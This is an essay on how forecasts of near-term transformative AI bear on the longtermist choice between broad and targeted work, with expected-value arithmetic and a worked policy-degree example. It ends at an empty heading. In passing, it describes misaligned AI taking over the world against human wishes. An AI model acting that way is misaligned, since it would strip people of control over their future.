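# How Near-Term Transformative AI Changes the Choice Between Broad and Targeted Longtermist Work

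## Broad work, targeted work and the forecasts for transformative AI

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least very much. That future spans thousands or even millions of years, whereas people usually use "long-term" to mean a few decades. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney define the strong form roughly as the claim that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future.

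Longtermists have argued for more than a decade over whether to do broad or targeted work. Broad work aims to make society better at handling whatever comes, by improving its institutions, its public reasoning or the values people hold. Targeted work addresses a particular danger, such as advanced AI. The choice depends partly on how much time longtermists have, so forecasts of when AI will transform the world have become part of the argument.

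### Broad and targeted work

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. This claim leaves open how people today should try to alter that path. In a talk that summer, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), he distinguished targeted work, which concentrates on specific pivotal challenges and opportunities, from broad work, which aims at "enhancing humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of possible future challenges".

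Reducing the chance of war between great powers is broad work because countries at peace can more easily cooperate against almost any threat, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, is targeted work because its long-run value depends on AI becoming very powerful. Beckstead was sympathetic to broad work, reasoning that someone in 1500 who cared about long-distance communication would have done better teaching than designing telephones.

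The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two things that the word "broad" can conflate: the number of causal paths from the work to its benefit, and the number of steps along the way. Promoting peace has many paths and many steps, while handing out bed nets against malaria has one path and about three steps. But a theorist's work on a single danger may also require many steps before anyone can use the result. This matters when time is short, because the steps take time regardless of how many paths there are.

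### Todd's two questions

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, offered a finer division in the podcast interview *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020). He first set aside speed-ups, such as making a discovery a few years before someone else would have, because they bring about much the same future sooner. He said longtermist researchers mostly look for path changes, which alter how good the future is for the rest of history. The clearest example is an existential catastrophe, an event such as human extinction that leaves the rest of the future with far less value than it could have had.

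Todd suspected that the effects of most of what we do fade over the centuries. Longtermists therefore look for unusual moments when actions have lasting effects, and his division is based on two questions about those moments.

Longtermists disagree about whether the decisive moment will come within the next few decades, and so within a working life. Patient longtermists think it will not, or see nothing special about the present. They want to build up resources for whoever will face the moment: a larger movement, better research on priorities and invested money. Urgent longtermists think the moment is near, but they disagree about whether we know what it is. Broad urgent longtermists think we do not, so they work on risk factors, which are conditions that make many kinds of catastrophe more likely. Todd's example, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, is great power conflict. Targeted urgent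 longtermists think we do know, and they work on specific problems such as AI safety or biological risks. Todd split this last group again, because some people focus on AI out of concern that the design of AI systems might lock in a set of values that later generations could not change, rather than out of concern about outright disaster.

Todd's interviewer, Arden Koehler, questioned the middle position. Todd had borrowed three conditions for an influential time from the philosopher Will MacAskill: a great deal depends on what happens, people can affect it, and they know what it is. Koehler asked why people shouldn't be patient if the third condition fails. Todd, who had himself called the position "slightly odd", agreed that ignorance favours patience but thought the other two conditions could outweigh it.

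He also said that people most often confuse the broad position with the patient one. Both can lead to the same job, such as improving how governments cooperate, but the broad urgent longtermist needs the improvement to take hold within a few decades, while the patient longtermist can wait for centuries.

How soon the influential period comes also affects how fast to spend. Todd drew on a model by Phil Trammell, a researcher on patient philanthropy. Someone who thinks the next hundred years are unusually influential would give away a couple of percent of their money each year, and a patient longtermist perhaps one percentage point less. Someone who thinks the same of the next ten years would give away closer to 10 percent. People who count as "urgent" longtermists should therefore give at quite different rates, and their rates differ greatly from a patient longtermist's only if they think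 the influential period is short.

A forecast that AI will soon transform the world bears on both of Todd's questions, because it identifies a decisive moment and places it within a person's working life. How fully it answers them depends on what the forecaster means by transformation and how sure the forecaster is.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Toby Ord gives three illustrations in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be heavily disrupted. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has become hard to use as systems approach that level.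 Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualify. He would set the bar higher, but accepts that this is debatable.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives, and a single year is a bad substitute for it. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting transformative AI early. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that this would happen by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80 percent interval, which leaves a 10 percent chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

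Ord also divided the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of recent years, described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took the title as a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

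Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be wide. Well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone who gives a narrow forecast is assuming that others who know as much are mistaken. Most of those others also hold wide distributions themselves. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled 80 percent intervals stretched from years to centuries.

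### The forecasts and their thresholds

Kokotajlo now works with Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and others at the AI Futures Project, which updates its forecasts every few months and uses its own milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the threshold in the Kokotajlo forecast above. Only this last milestone comes close to Ord's transformative AI. The time between the milestones depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

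The table compares the main forecasts. The AI Futures row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reported its expert panel's views in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The remaining forecasts come from Forethought.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher; Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Likely in 2027; 35–65% before 2028. Both assume no substantial deliberate slowdown |
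| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, early 2025 | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | Median 2032 |
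| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

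Some of the spread comes from differences in the forecasts' thresholds and conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a demanding test, which makes its date later. It also excludes futures in which such AI arrives after 2100 or never, which makes the date earlier. The AI Futures forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so its dates are also earlier than an unconditional forecast would give.

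The AI Futures forecasts have also changed a lot within one year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change was due to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete. Both forecasters had thought this length doubled about every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimates four months and Lifland four and a half.

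By August the dates had become only slightly earlier, although the method had changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and extended that trend. They judged events to be moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead thought the model's output was too confident and cut it to a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. So even within this group, one author left a 20 percent chance that the earliest milestone would take more than eight years.

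Then METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50 percent, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. They and their co-authors now all expect one in 2027.

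That is a large shift for one report to cause, though the authors call it their biggest single source. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the part of the evidence on which any extrapolation most depends. Although Mowshowitz expects rapid progress, in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

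Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This evidence counts against assuming that one company's acceleration reflects the pace of the whole industry. It does not directly contradict METR's report, because METR was looking at Anthropic and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data.

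The recent record favours those who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Eighteen months is a short test for a forecast about 2050, and the results are weak evidence about how soon better AI would double the rate of technological progress. Together with the November update, they are a good reason to move probability towards the next few years, but a much weaker reason to drop the later ones.

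### How "long" timelines became short

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has pointed out that "short" and "long" timelines no longer mean what they did. In her comparison, as Forethought reports it, a short timeline before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 meant something like ten to twenty years, and people who held one argued that preparation might take that long and should begin at once. A long timeline meant no sign of AGI within thirty years, if it came this century at all, and people who held one saw no point in working on the control of advanced AI yet. Today people with short timelines speak of five years or less, and many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty.

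Forecasts on the site Metaculus shifted in the same way. Over one five-year period, its users' average forecast for the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five. Some forecasts are still long. The Forecasting Research Institute's median is more than twenty years away, and Ord's interval extends into the next century. But Erdil, Ord's good example of someone with long timelines, expects the full automation of remote work around 2045. Before ChatGPT, a forecast of about twenty years would have counted as short, though only just.

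## The argument that slow improvements will arrive too late

Many arguments for broad work start from how little people know about the distant future. If transformative AI is only years away, longtermists already know of an event they want to influence, and may have little time to do so. Slow work then loses some of its value, and how much depends on how long the work takes and whose forecast one believes.

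### Why a near event changes the telephone story

In Beckstead's telephone story, teaching is the better choice in 1500 because nobody yet has any idea how a telephone might work.

Beckstead listed three conditions for this story to hold: future people will want the technology if it is possible, they will be vastly better at creating it, and nobody today has a very effective way of working on it directly. He was writing about infinitely good outcomes, and argued that anyone who hopes for one should help humanity survive and flourish, and leave the search to more capable descendants. The same reasoning applies to any distant goal that nobody yet understands.

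The EA Forum encyclopedia has two similar stories, both from essayists. Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800, who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology. If he had tried to pick one specific issue that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly have picked the wrong one, whereas world peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would have been good choices. Gwern Branwen imagined an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse to prevent the destruction of humanity. He could instead have contributed a little to the economic and scientific growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes.

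If transformative AI arrives within ten years, most of the people who will have to handle it are already adults, so the problem can't be left to a later, far more capable generation. Researchers can also work on the problem directly by experimenting on today's AI systems. Future people may well want to fix whatever goes wrong, but they would be unable to after an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

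Ord has answered the historical stories in much the same way, according to the EA Forum entry. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can achieve far more today than it could in 1500 or 1800. Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work, so one more person adds more to targeted work. He thinks this should settle the matter even for people who disagree, within reason, about which kind is better in itself.

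I put less weight on that ratio than Ord does, since hardly anyone funds a school or a court for its effects on the far future.

  A broad project that somebody did choose for that reason might have very little money.

Even if AI will arrive soon, much about it is still unknown. Someone who was certain that it would arrive in 2035 could still be wrong about which company would build it and which safety methods would work on it. The date still matters a great deal. Todd says that a common argument for acting urgently, in practice, is that AI could be a danger within the next few decades, a case he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He found that even patient longtermists would spend something on AI safety today.

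### The premises

The argument for putting targeted work first has four premises:

1. The arrival of transformative AI will decide much of how good the long-run future is.
2. Work can influence this only if it takes effect before AI arrives.
3. Broad work usually takes longer to have its effect than targeted work on AI does.
4. At least some targeted work on AI can take effect in time.

The conclusion that longtermists should move effort from broad work to targeted work on AI does not strictly follow. Broad work that will probably come too late could still be the better choice if it would do enough good in the cases where it comes in time. Supporting the conclusion therefore requires estimates of how likely broad work is to come too late, and of how much better it would be than targeted work if it came in time.

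### What a delay costs

For each year t in which transformative AI might arrive, take the probability of arrival in that year, p(t), and multiply it by the benefit that the work will have delivered by then, b(t). The expected value of the work is the sum of these products, plus s, which stands for whatever benefit survives AI's arrival even when the work comes too late:

**Expected value = Σ p(t) × b(t) + s**

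A lot of work does almost nothing until it is complete. In that case, b(t) is zero until the work takes effect and equals the full benefit after that. If work that takes effect after AI arrives has no value, the expected value is the full benefit multiplied by the probability that the work takes effect before AI arrives.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan it, win a contract, write it and get it published, and then another year or more for people to read it and act on it. He gives only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. He had previously thought that AI was too close for him to start another book.

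Dividing 1 by the chance of being in time shows how many times better slow work has to be than work that takes effect at once. The percentiles that Ord published with Forethought in March 2026, for Kokotajlo's forecast and for his own, give these results:

| Forecast | Time to effect | Chance of being in time | How many times better the work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1 year | 90% | 1.1 |
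| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | 25 years | 10% | 10 |
| Ord | 3 years | 90% | 1.1 |
| Ord | 5 years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Ord | about 12 years | 50% | 2 |
| Ord | 100 years | 10% | 10 |

Targeted work takes time too, so the fair comparison is between its delay and that of broad work. On Ord's figures, a broad reform that takes twelve years has a 50 percent chance of being in time and a targeted project that takes three has a 90 percent chance, so the reform has to be 1.8 times as good to be equally worthwhile. On Kokotajlo's figures, a reform that takes twenty-five years has to be five times as good as a project that takes four.

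These penalties are smaller than the phrase "too late" suggests. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will remain the best about half the time once the person allows for AI. This fits his own forecast, on which such an option loses between a fifth and a half of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast it loses at least half, and far fewer such options would remain the best.

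Forecasts have also changed since March. In November, the AI Futures Project put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent without a deliberate slowdown. On those figures, work that takes effect at the start of 2028 has to be about 1.5 to 3 times as good to match work that takes effect immediately. Kokotajlo's March forecast implied a penalty of that size only for work that took several years.

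Ord also expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which gives direct work done today an extra multiplier. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that slow work will finish too late. The formula also gives a benefit the same weight whichever year AI arrives, but people who think an early arrival would be more dangerous want to give the early years more weight.

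### Benefits that grow, and benefits that survive

Some broad work has benefits that arrive gradually and compound. Suppose a reform raises a country's annual growth by half a percentage point. After ten years the country is about 5 percent richer than it would have been, and after fifty years about 28 percent richer. If transformative AI arrives after ten years, the reform will have produced less than a fifth of the gain it would have produced by year fifty.

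This seems to be a strong reason against slow reforms, but it also makes the later dates in a forecast more important. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving in ten years and a 20 percent chance of arriving in fifty. The expected gain by the time it arrives is 0.8 × 5 plus 0.2 × 28, or a little under 10 percent, and more than half of this comes from the later date. Someone who planned only for the most likely date would put the gain at 5 percent, about half its expected value.

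A country that is 5 percent richer will not necessarily handle AI 5 percent better. It might handle AI no better, or use the money to build AI faster. For a longtermist who accepts the premises, the extra wealth matters only to the extent that it makes AI turn out better.

Ord thinks that compounding is one of the main ways slow projects can overcome the penalty for delay. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, in 2009. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A multiplier in the thousands would outweigh even the tenfold penalty in the table. But Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded. Anyone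 deciding whether to found something today has to multiply its potential impact by the chance of such growth, and most new organisations do not grow like that.

Dafoe's field, AI governance, is also evidence against the premise that targeted work is quicker, because it is targeted and took about a decade to build. Ord's list of slow projects includes doctorates, foundational research and training students in AI safety, and many of these are targeted too. The arithmetic favours quick work, so it favours targeted work only where that is quicker than broad work.

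The table leaves out benefits that continue after AI arrives. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research humans could not make practical for decades may still be worth starting, because capable AI systems could later take it up. Even a very incomplete research agenda would help people direct those systems towards the right questions. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, the value of the work depends on how well people understand a line of research when AI becomes able to continue it.

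The slowest work is worth much more if even a small share of its value survives when AI arrives first. Suppose a project takes twenty-five years to have an effect and would keep 30 percent of its value if AI arrived before then. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it has a 10 percent chance of being in time, so its expected value is 10 percent of the full benefit plus 30 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 37 percent in total. The project then has to be 2.7 times as good as instant work, rather than the ten times required if none of its value survived. The 30 percent is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. But for work this slow, the share that survives matters more than a few years' difference in the forecast.

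The Industrial Revolution gives some reason to think the share is above zero. Countries, religions and political systems lasted through it, and people who had campaigned earlier for democracy or against slavery influenced the industrial societies that followed. Whether the same would be true of AI depends on how complete the change is. Very little of what reformers had built would survive if AI systems took over, but a good deal might if people kept control.

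### Rethink Priorities' objections

In 2025, Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined a much stronger version of the argument. They were responding to people who thought that AI had made work on every other problem useless, or nearly so, at least for now. In their reconstruction of the reasoning, work on other problems can significantly affect the value of the future only by affecting how the AI revolution goes. The only effective thing to do is therefore to make that revolution go well, and the only effective way to do this is to work directly on AI, for example on safety and alignment.

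Some people reach the bottleneck claim because they expect aligned AI to solve the other problems anyway. Clatterbuck and her co-author replied that problems often remain unsolved for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. For example, effective treatments for HIV exist, but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure for delivering them. They also noted that this argument for leaving problems to AI would count against working on AI safety, since a sufficiently capable AI might solve that too.

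Others expect misaligned AI to kill everyone and make all other work pointless, but unless this is very likely, other work keeps most of its value. If the chance is 10 percent, there is still a 90 percent chance that it won't happen. Nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it.

Others think AI will change the world so unpredictably that it is best to save resources and wait. Clatterbuck and her co-author answered that if work on a cause stops, its experts leave, and there may be nobody to restart it.

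Their more general objection to the bottleneck is that AI may arrive as many changes, spread over years and reaching different places and industries at different times, rather than as a single event. They give the example of someone researching health infrastructure in a poor country. If AI transforms the country's options next year, the research is probably useless, but if that takes twenty years, the research might do a great deal of good first. They also recall Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of this happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional forces continued to matter.

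One failed prediction is weak evidence about a different technology, and the world may have been lucky to avoid nuclear war. The point about patchy arrival is stronger. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* sets out the beliefs someone must hold to focus almost entirely on artificial general intelligence. One is that AI will change little until extremely advanced agents appear, because progress towards them will be too fast for other AI-driven technologies to develop and spread. The November forecasts make this more plausible. But anyone who doubts it should expect several transformations, and work that is too late for one might be in time for the next.

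Clatterbuck and her co-author raised two objections to the claim that only direct AI work is effective. The first is that other work may also help AI go well, for instance by improving the institutions that will have to handle it. The second is that unpredictability undermines AI work too. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, it is hard to know whether a given safety project or law will help. Some AI work may even do harm, since people worried about AI risk have founded and funded companies that sped up AI development.

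If transformative AI arrives late, that hurts some targeted work, just as an early arrival hurts broad work. Ord, writing for Forethought, describes a 2035 in which there may be different leading companies, a different kind of AI and a different political order. Nine years before he wrote, large language models did not exist. Targeted work that depends on the details of today's companies could be finished in time and still be out of date when transformative AI arrives. Broad work has less of this problem because it does not depend on those details.

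Still, unpredictability affects some kinds of work more than others. An alignment researcher can test a method on current systems and find out within months whether it works on them. Someone trying to improve a country's public reasoning may wait years for any result, and then has to guess how it will affect AI.

### Useless or outweighed

Critics of the Rethink Priorities piece replied that it had answered the wrong claim. They argued that AI work could be the better choice even if other work keeps much of its value, because AI might be so important that work on it outweighs nearly everything else. Clatterbuck and her co-author had deliberately set this question aside as too large. They accepted that it was important but doubted that AI work is always the better choice.

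Another critic proposed a moderate version, in which AI reduces the expected value of other work by 50 to 90 percent. Work that kept 30 percent of its value would still be quite useful, but it would beat AI work only if it had originally been more than three times as good. A large shift of money and careers could therefore still make sense.

The authors rejected a uniform discount because AI raises the value of some projects, such as making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. The main obstacle for an attacker now is knowing how to make such a weapon, so restricting ingredients helps only somewhat. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle, and restricting them becomes much more valuable. One critic doubted that there were many such cases, since a project that looked excellent before anyone considered AI will not usually look better afterwards.

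The critics are right that a longtermist choosing between broad and targeted work should ask which does more for the long run. Many of the benefits that Clatterbuck and her co-author defend, such as five years of better health or less animal suffering before AI arrives, are real and may be large, but they matter little to someone who cares mainly about the next million years. Showing that broad work keeps some of its value therefore does not answer the question. Neither does a general claim that AI is important, because some broad work may be among the better ways to influence AI.

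### Plans that do not depend on the date

Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* that the date AGI arrives matters less than people think. Whatever the date, he wrote, someone has to improve risk assessment, get AI companies to coordinate, begin serious regulation, do basic safety research and bring competent people into companies and governments. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much.

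But almost everything on Brundage's list is targeted work. He shows that people who have already chosen to work on AI can often ignore the date, which is little help in deciding whether to choose AI over slower, broader work. He also makes an exception for extreme differences, such as one year versus a hundred. That exception now covers a lot, because Ord's forecast alone spans almost that whole range.

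Some replies to *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* came from people whose plans depended on when AGI would arrive. An alignment researcher said that with five years left he would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their flaws. With ten he would look for new concepts to scale up later, and with twenty he would put more into building the field and mentoring people. He thought the proportional difference between timelines mattered more than the number of years, so going from five years to ten would change a plan much more than going from twenty to twenty-five. Another reply, about broad work, said that if the median forecast for AI is twenty years, a technology that takes thirty years to have its effect loses more than half its importance.

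For some very expensive projects, doubling the chance that powerful AI arrives within ten years doubles the chance that anyone will use the result, and so doubles the amount worth spending on the project. Brundage was sceptical of most projects that expensive, but agreed that he should have mentioned them as a counterexample.

### 80,000 Hours changes course

In 2025, Todd's old organisation, 80,000 Hours, acted on a version of the argument. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had continued to research and promote careers in many other areas. It would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI.

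Its reasons closely match the premises. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive soon, that people could influence it in the period before laws and norms were in place, and that it could help more people use that period. It suggested that others consider whether to "shorten your impact-payoff horizons", whatever cause they work on.

80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and did not claim that everyone should work on AI. It kept its existing articles online and went ahead with a career guide book that was nearly ready and already had a publisher. This is consistent with the formula, because only the time still to come counts against a project, so an almost finished book risks much less than one not yet planned.

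The organisation has since made its dates a little later. Its announcement referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, and now refers to the next decade. It thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. It must therefore think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030, so work that takes effect by then should keep more than half its value. The organisation kept the same strategy, which is reasonable because most of the reasons for it would still apply if AGI arrived a few years later.

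80,000 Hours acknowledges that its shift towards AI leaves other areas more neglected, and it hoped that new organisations would offer careers advice on subjects such as nuclear security. As more people follow the argument and move into AI, an additional person working in another area becomes more valuable. 80,000 Hours also judges its own projects by how much they help AI go better, not by how closely they relate to AI. Broad work could meet that standard if it improved how society handles AI soon enough.

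## A policy degree, and how much weight early arrival deserves

Anyone who stops work to train gives up some years now to be more useful later. If transformative AI arrives soon, those may be the years when their work would have mattered most. A public policy degree can lead to broad or targeted work, so we can use it to examine timing alone before comparing the two.

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), written for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin imagines a student choosing between an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's from January 2027 to December 2028. After the degree, the student would have 40 percent more impact per year than if they had gone straight into the job. This advantage would end after 2036, when the rest of their record would matter more. Apart from the degree's effect, yearly impact stays constant. Levin calls this a dramatic oversimplification,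 but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Deadlines and decisions

If AI arrives at the end of 2033 and nothing the person does afterwards counts, going straight to work gives seven years of impact. Taking the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the impact, which also comes to seven years' worth, so the two choices tie.

Levin then follows Ord in replacing the single arrival date with a probability distribution, and the degree comes out only slightly ahead. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the student has lost two years of work and gained nothing. If it arrives at the end of 2036, the student has worked eight years at 1.4 times the impact, which equals 11.2 ordinary years, against ten for someone who went straight to work. Because the largest possible loss (2 years) exceeds the largest possible gain (1.2 years), the degree is the better choice only if late arrival is a good deal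 more likely than early arrival.

Levin's main proposal is to ask what share of the important decisions falls in each period, which he calls decision importance, instead of treating the arrival of AI as a deadline. He expects the most important decisions to fall in the years on both sides of the main technical milestones, and thinks people have probably made some of them already. Others will come shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could wipe out humanity. If humanity survives, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure or expand civilisation.

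Levin largely defers to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, on when AI will reach particular abilities. That gives about a 25 percent chance that AI systems will do all AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50 percent chance by March 2031. Greenblatt's figures for decision importance are weighted towards later dates. In a conversation with Levin, he endorsed roughly 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent after that.

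Someone who goes straight to work covers every period up to 2036, for a total of 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The student misses the first 15 but has 1.4 times the impact over the other 45, for a total of 63. The 40 percent after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, because by then both are equally effective.

The degree now wins by only 63 to 60, a narrower margin than Levin's "more decisively" suggests. Moving a little over two percentage points of importance from 2029–2036 to the years before 2029 would reverse the result. Greenblatt changed a related estimate by much more than that in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raising his probability that AI will do all AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November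 forecasts would probably put more than 15 percent of decision importance before 2029, and might reject the degree on that basis alone.

### Adding leverage

A decision can be important even if one person can do little about it, so Levin also considers leverage, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given date. He estimates that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. He multiplies each period's importance by its leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

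| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Importance × weight | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The score for going straight to work is now 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. After rescaling, the scores are about 87 and 61. Levin concludes that it is "better to show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose".

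The weights come from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Levin used the median answers to a slightly different question. He admits this was crude and says the numbers may be totally wrong. He finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones.

However, his conclusion holds with a factor much smaller than three. If the weight on the years before 2029 is w, going straight to work scores 15w + 45, which matches the degree's 63 when w is 1.2. So on Greenblatt's figures, anyone who thinks work before 2029 has at least a quarter more leverage than work in the following eight years should skip the degree.

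At the full weight of three, the degree would have to double the person's yearly impact to break even. It would lose by about 82 to 103 even if its benefits never ran out. A student could also break even by doing 60 percent of a full-time employee's useful work during the course, but that is a lot to fit around a degree.

Assuming constant impact seems to favor the person who starts work at once, because new recruits to a policy office rarely have much influence in their first two years, and those years have triple weight here. But the graduate would also be a new recruit in 2029 and 2030. Suppose everyone has only 40 percent of their later impact in their first two years, and that importance is spread evenly within each period. Going straight to work then scores 63 and the degree 52.5.

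A third choice is to work first and study later. Someone who works for two years, takes the master's in 2029 and 2030 and has the 40 percent advantage from 2031 to 2036 scores 60.5 without the leverage weights and 90.5 with them. Studying at once scores 63 either way. Putting off the degree loses 2.5 points if early work deserves no extra weight, and gains 27.5 if Levin's weights are right. Someone who is unsure about the weights therefore has a strong reason to start work first.

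People who put off a degree often never take it. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's and says he probably won't go back. On these figures, that hardly matters, because never studying scores only half a point less than studying later.

### Reasons to favour early arrival

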